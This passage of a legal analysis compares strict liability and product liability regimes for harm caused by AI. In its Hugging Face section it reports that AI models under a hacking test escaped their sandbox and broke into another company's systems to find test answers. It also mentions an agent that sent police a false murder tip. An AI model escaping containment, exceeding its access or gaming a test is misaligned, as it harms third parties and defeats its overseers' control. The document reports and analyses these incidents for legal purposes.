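If a controller runs a boiler until it catches fire, that is probably an obvious malfunction, like the exploding glass bottle in recital 46. But the fire may have destroyed the controller, and the manufacturer may blame a worn valve in the boiler. Under Article 10(4), if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its connection with the fire, is likely. According to recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with records showing that the controller signalled the boiler to switch off but the valve stuck.

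The manufacturer might then argue that the controller was safe when it left the factory. Article 11 normally allows that defence, but not where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control, so the defence fails here. This is the biggest change for products that companies keep altering after sale.

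Article 13 also does not allow the manufacturer's liability to be reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, for instance a hacker who used a security flaw to overheat the boiler, if the product was also defective. Under Rylands, by contrast, the act of a stranger is a defence. The woman's own negligence can reduce her compensation, for instance if she had ignored an update that would have prevented the fire.

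Article 15 forbids member states to cap the compensation, and contract terms cannot limit it. Parliament's 2020 draft would have capped it at EUR 2 million. The time limits are tighter, though. She has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right expires ten years after the controller went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If the faulty update had arrived in 2038, she would have had no claim, even though the manufacturer still controlled the software. An exception applies if an update or continued learning changes the product so substantially that the law treats it as a new one.

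### Strict about care, less strict about defects

The directive is strict in that the manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that it tested the update carefully. But the woman must still establish a defect, with or without the help of a presumption. Under Parliament's draft, the victim of a listed system would have had to prove only that the system caused the harm. The difference is small when a boiler catches fire, but it grows when a system does harm while working about as well as anyone could expect, because the court must then decide how safe the public is entitled to expect the system to be.

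Bertolini objects that the 1985 directive let fault-based reasoning back in "under the guise of strict liability", and that the new directive keeps the development-risk defence. Bertolini also points out that few victims sued under the old directive and fewer won. The objection to the defence is more serious than this point about lawsuits, which is weaker evidence than it looks because court cases do not include claims that companies settled.

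Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot plead its own ignorance. The special rule for updates does not remove this defence, because it applies only to the argument that the defect arose after sale. If the update contained an ordinary programming error, testing could have found it and the defence would fail. But if the controller had learned, over an unusually cold winter, a way of switching the boiler on and off that no known test would have revealed, the manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

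By contrast, Recital 32 of the European Union directive says that a company whose product can start to behave unexpectedly should still be liable when that behaviour hurts someone. Article 11 prevails over a recital and makes no exception for systems that learn. The two are compatible, however, if the defect is the design that let the controller exceed a safe temperature, rather than the particular pattern it learned. In 2027 any engineer would know that learning systems can behave unexpectedly, and a fixed temperature limit would have prevented the fire. The manufacturer would then be liable even if nobody could have predicted the pattern, much as a Rylands defendant is liable when the kind of damage was foreseeable but the mechanism was not. This seems the better reading, although the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on it. It would not help injured people much where nobody knew of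 an effective safeguard.

The date for judging the state of knowledge is also unclear. Article 11 refers to when the product reached the market "or" the period in which the manufacturer controlled it, and a manufacturer would prefer the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a company that continues to update a product must also keep up with research into its dangers.

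Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific categories of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. Inside Privacy reported in June 2026 that Finland's bill did not include the defence, while Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had chosen to keep it, some with exceptions for particular sectors. The same undiscoverable defect could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

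### The start date and the room left for national law

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products marketed before 9 December stay under the 1985 directive, which did not expressly cover software. The new directive's original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products marketed that day under neither directive. A correction published on 7 May 2026 changed the date.

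Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. By 19 June, according to Inside Privacy, Hungary had adopted its law, and the nine other countries just named had published bills. The bills differed on evidence. Denmark's would let courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, whereas Finland's would let them control only how a company presents existing evidence. The owner of the burned house might therefore get a readable account of the update in Denmark but only the logs in Finland.

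Article 3 forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive on the matters it governs, except where it allows them to differ. For example, they cannot excuse victims who sue a manufacturer under the directive from proving a defect. But Article 2(4) preserves claims on grounds other than defectiveness. Recital 9 gives the examples of warranties, fault, and the strict liability of operators for damage caused by genetically modified organisms.

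A national law that made the operators of delivery robots strictly liable would fit this last example well. The operator would pay because it ran a dangerous machine, whether or not the machine was defective. A state could therefore adopt much of Parliament's 2020 draft in national law, including compulsory insurance. It is less certain that a state could make manufacturers liable simply for having made the robots, since a court might see that as product liability without the defect requirement.

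Member states can adopt strict liability themselves, as they could have under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, but the withdrawal left them with no common rules for claims against operators. Bertolini expects them to adopt different rules, and notes that Germany already has a law on automated driving. A company running the same robot in several countries might then be strictly liable in one and liable only for carelessness in another.

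## Who would pay under each regime when an AI system causes harm?

Whether an injured person receives any compensation may depend more on which rules apply than on how the accident happened. The table compares the Rylands rule, the American rule derived from it, the 2020 draft regulation and the 2024 Product Liability Directive. The column on the 2020 draft covers only AI systems listed as high-risk in the draft's annex. The draft would have made operators of other AI systems liable unless they disproved fault.

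| | Rylands rule | American rule | 2020 draft regulation | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dangerous thing kept for a non-natural use escapes from land | An activity that is not in common usage and stays highly risky despite care causes harm | A listed AI system causes harm | A defective product causes harm |
| Who pays | Whoever keeps the thing on the land | Whoever carries on the activity | All the operators, jointly | The manufacturer; sometimes the importer or others |
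| Who can claim | People and companies with an interest in the affected land | Anyone harmed | People and companies other than the operator | People, or those who take over their claims |
| Losses | Foreseeable property damage, but not death or injury | Death, injury, damage to land and goods | Death, injury, property damage, significant immaterial harm that causes economic loss | Death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, loss of private data |
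| Main defences | Act of God, act of a stranger, consent, claimant's default, statutory authority | Mainly the claimant's own conduct; varies by state | Force majeure, claimant's fault | Product never marketed or put into service, undiscoverable defect, claimant's fault |
| Cap | None | None in the rule itself | EUR 2 million for death or injury, EUR 1 million for other harm | None allowed |

### A drone crash with no defect

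Suppose a delivery drone crashes in a market square and injures ten bystanders. The operator has maintained it properly, and the court accepts, based on the manufacturer's records, that the drone was as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

The bystanders would get nothing under the Rylands rule, because it does not cover personal injury. It is also doubtful that a drone "escapes" when its operator sends it out on purpose. In England they might get compensation under separate legislation on aircraft damage, if it covers the drone.

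The American rule does cover injuries, but the bystanders would have to show that drone delivery creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes care. A single flight is much less dangerous than blasting, and the more drones there are, the easier it is to call them common. Unless their state has a special rule for damage from aircraft, the bystanders would probably lose.

Victims harmed by an AI system that was not defective would recover nothing under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive. Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate victims who cannot recover from any liable company, but only for damage caused by a defective product.

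Under Parliament's 2020 draft, the operator would have to pay if the annex listed drones as high-risk, as Voss had proposed, although the ten victims would share one capped sum. With the annex left empty, the operator could avoid liability by proving that it had chosen, launched, monitored and updated the drone properly.

### The intrusion on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two AI models, one of them unreleased. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, describes the data known to have been taken as fairly benign, but notes that OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. This section assumes that Hugging Face wants to recover the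 cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage, and that each regime in turn applies to everything that happened.

A court could probably treat a model as a "thing" under the Rylands rule. Blackburn J's formula covers anything likely to do mischief if it escapes, and his examples included fumes. An escape from land would be harder to show. A model can intrude on another company's computers without its own files leaving the building, and the building may belong to a cloud provider. Hugging Face would also need an interest in land that had been damaged, and copying data does not damage land, so its claim would fail even if the court accepted everything else.

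The American rule requires physical harm to people, land or goods, but not an escape. Hugging Face lost time and money, but as far as is known, the intrusion did no physical damage. The claim would be much stronger if a model had shut down a hospital's ventilators.

The 2024 directive would not help Hugging Face either. The intrusion came before the directive's start date in December 2026, and a company cannot claim for its own losses. If the same thing happened in 2027, a private user could claim for destroyed or corrupted private data, but not for data that had only been copied.

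It is less clear whether a model under test has been "put into service". Under the European Union's definition, this happens when a business starts to use a product in the EU that was not already on the market there. A manufacturer can be someone who develops a product for its own use, so a company that used its own unreleased model in Paris to write software would probably have put the model into service. Testing what the model can do is harder to describe as use, and a company that proves it was only testing would probably escape liability.

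The 2020 draft applied whether or not a product was on the market, covered virtual activity, and allowed companies to claim. Hugging Face would have had to show property damage or, more plausibly, significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. The recitals define such harm as an impairment of "personal interests", which a company might struggle to prove.

The system would almost certainly not have been on the list, because the adopted annex was empty and none of Voss's five entries fits a language model in a laboratory. OpenAI would then have had to disprove fault under Article 8, which could have been difficult. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint that alleges OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk cyber activity. If that is right, and if the company did not notice the intrusion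 for days, it could hardly prove that it had monitored the system properly. Hugging Face's best claim under any of the four regimes would therefore have been for presumed fault, which would also have avoided the EUR 1 million cap that applied only to listed systems.

The lawsuit will not settle who pays, because it does not seek damages. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, filed it in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, seeking an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access to computers. Hugging Face is not a party. The group is suing under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, and says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It also cites AB 316, a California law that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. Parliament's draft had a similar provision. OpenAI calls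 the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### Should courts extend the common law?

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks that American courts or state legislatures should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. AI companies say that models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards will remain imperfect, so some risk remains however careful the companies are. Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes monthly, and companies could not pass the cost of accidents on to the public. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly liable.

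Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, but thinks courts could extend it, especially to cyberattacks with physical effects. Porcaro's "perfect example", the OpenAI incident, is less convincing. The argument for strict liability is strongest when care cannot remove the risk, but Porcaro says OpenAI tested the model "with few safeguards". If better safeguards would have prevented the intrusion, the incident is a good example of negligence. A better example for strict liability would be a laboratory that took every known precaution and still lost control of a model.

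Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, makes the narrower claim that some uses of AI already satisfy the six-factor American test, provided they harm people, land or personal property. Henson's main example is a tool for selecting patients for extra medical care, which favoured White patients over Black ones. Henson argues that negligence suits such tools badly because it depends on what a defendant could foresee, and even the developers do not know how the systems reach their results.

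Henson would drop two of the six factors: common usage and whether the activity suits its location. Location matters little for software, but dropping common usage is harder to justify. Without that factor, the test could cover ordinary hospital software used on millions of patients, and a court would have to decide which errors were dangerous enough for strict liability. Parliament's recitals, by contrast, distinguished medical uses such as surgery from random danger to the public.

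The more useful part of Henson's proposal is insurance, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American statute on nuclear accidents. The Act requires each nuclear operator to buy its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every licensed operator contributes a share, up to a limit. An AI version would compensate victims even when the company responsible could not pay, and would give companies a reason to care about their competitors' safety. But a court deciding one lawsuit cannot make a whole industry contribute to a fund, so the scheme needs legislation.

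Judges may not want to extend the rule in Rylands to AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Anat Lior of Drexel University adds that claimants do not always need to understand the software. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

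UK Human Rights Blog also doubts that English courts will extend Rylands, although it accepts that an escaped AI agent is likely to do mischief. It expects negligence to cover most of the reported incidents, with trespass to goods, the tort of interfering with someone's belongings, perhaps filling the gaps. Early in 2026 the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. But that intrusion was deliberate, and no English court has yet decided whether an unintended intrusion by an AI system counts as trespass.

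The blog is probably right about what the courts will do, but negligence law could leave the first victim of a new danger without compensation. On the blog's analysis, OpenAI may not have been negligent in July if it could not reasonably have known of the weakness in its test environment, or if the escape was unforeseeable. After July, AI companies know much more about what their models can do, so the next victim would have a better claim in negligence, whereas strict liability would treat both victims alike.

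### What an English claimant has now

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published its final statement on unintended harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. It concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special AI regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Some victims may still have no remedy, because there is generally no liability without fault, and a company is not liable for an AI system's acts as an employer is for an employee's. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain.

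The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products. As Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains, the Act covers AI built into a physical object such as a robot, but probably not AI supplied purely as software. The bystanders could therefore sue the drone's manufacturer under the Act if they could show a defect. A company in Hugging Face's position in England could not use the Act and would have to rely on negligence or trespass.

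In its consultation *Product liability*, which opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027, the Law Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however the customer receives them, and to compensate for the destruction or corruption of data. Courts could also presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the producer disproves it. These proposals would bring English law closer to the 2024 directive but keep the existing defences and the requirement of a defect. The drone's victims would still recover nothing under the reformed Act. The Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate.

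### A list or a standard

A legislated list gives companies more certainty. A drone operator can check an annex and buy insurance before the first flight. Under the American rule, the operator may have to wait for a court to decide whether drones are in common usage.

Both methods take time. Parliament's draft gave Parliament and the Council two months to object to each amendment of the list, and either could extend that period by another two months. The critical sectors could be changed only once a year. A court can apply an existing standard to a new machine without waiting for an amendment, but only after someone has been harmed and has sued. Fletcher won in the House of Lords seven years after starting his claim, according to the UK Human Rights Blog.

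A standard ought to cover unforeseen systems better than a list does. In 2020, hardly anyone drafting a list of dangerous AI would have thought of a language model that breaks out of a test. A court can apply the words "likely to do mischief" to such a model without an amendment, but the Rylands rule would still not help Hugging Face, because the rule requires a connection with land. A legislature can cover unforeseen systems by adding a general rule to its list, as Parliament did with presumed fault.

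A disadvantage of the standard is that it can apply retroactively. When a court first decides that an activity is abnormally dangerous, the decision applies to an accident that has already happened, when it is too late for the defendant to take precautions or buy insurance. This is less unfair if the danger was obvious. A list normally applies only to the future, though Parliament's resolution also suggested backdating some entries to the first proven incident, which would have removed much of the certainty a list is meant to provide.

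### Would strict liability make AI companies more careful?

Interest in strict liability grew after the July incident. On 30 September, several American senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies seeking to profit from AI. Those companies are divided on liability. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on AI catastrophes, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

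*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) raises the objections that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Suppose a safety test costs EUR 1 million and reduces the chance of a EUR 200 million accident from 2% to 1%. The test is worth running because it prevents an average loss of EUR 2 million. A strictly liable company that can pay for the accident has reason to run it, because it would otherwise bear that loss. Under negligence, the company has the same incentive only if it expects a court to call skipping the test careless. That is uncertain while there are few accepted standards for testing AI, although Calo points out that negligence has led to better computer security.

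The incentive disappears if the company cannot pay. With assets of only EUR 50 million, it saves an average of EUR 0.5 million by running the test, which is less than the test costs. A low cap has the same effect on a rich company. Under the EUR 2 million maximum for death and injury in Parliament's 2020 draft, the test would save the company an average of EUR 20,000. The draft might have compensated victims of small accidents quite well, but it would have done little to make companies prevent large ones. Compulsory insurance with much higher limits would help if insurers charged careful companies less.

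Strict liability also cannot make anyone pay if nobody knows whose system caused the harm. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the authorities months later, apparently after finding the incidents in its own logs. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. Disclosure rules like this make strict liability more useful. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports liability for AI companies but rejects the argument that it makes regulation unnecessary.

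One objection to strict liability is that developers who publish an open-source model for free cannot monitor its users, withdraw it or charge enough to cover the damage. An online post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, answers that whoever deploys the model should be liable. The 2020 draft would have had a similar effect, since a developer who merely published a model would not have been a backend operator. The 2024 directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. It also lets a small software company and a manufacturer that uses its program agree that the manufacturer will not recover compensation from the company for a defect in the program.

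These exemptions protect volunteers, but they could leave victims with a claim against an anonymous user who has no money. That gap is serious if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is right that powerful open-source models will bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". Porcaro suggests making the hosting company jointly liable. This would narrow the gap, because a cloud provider can usually pay and can refuse dangerous customers, but it would not help when someone runs the model on their own computer.

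Kahn's remaining objection is about competition. If an AI company has to pay for any harm its customers cause with a model, it may prefer to run the service itself so that it controls the risk and keeps the profit. A start-up that sells medical software built on the model could then find its supplier competing with it, or lose access to the model.

The usual reply is to divide the cost according to control. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that businesses that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. The 2020 draft divided the cost this way by letting an operator that had paid the victim recover from the others. But if one operator could not pay its share, the rest had to cover it, so an AI company that counted as a backend operator would have had good reason to avoid customers with little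 money. The draft also required those customers to carry insurance, which would have removed much of that reason, though a start-up would still have had to find an insurer willing to cover it.
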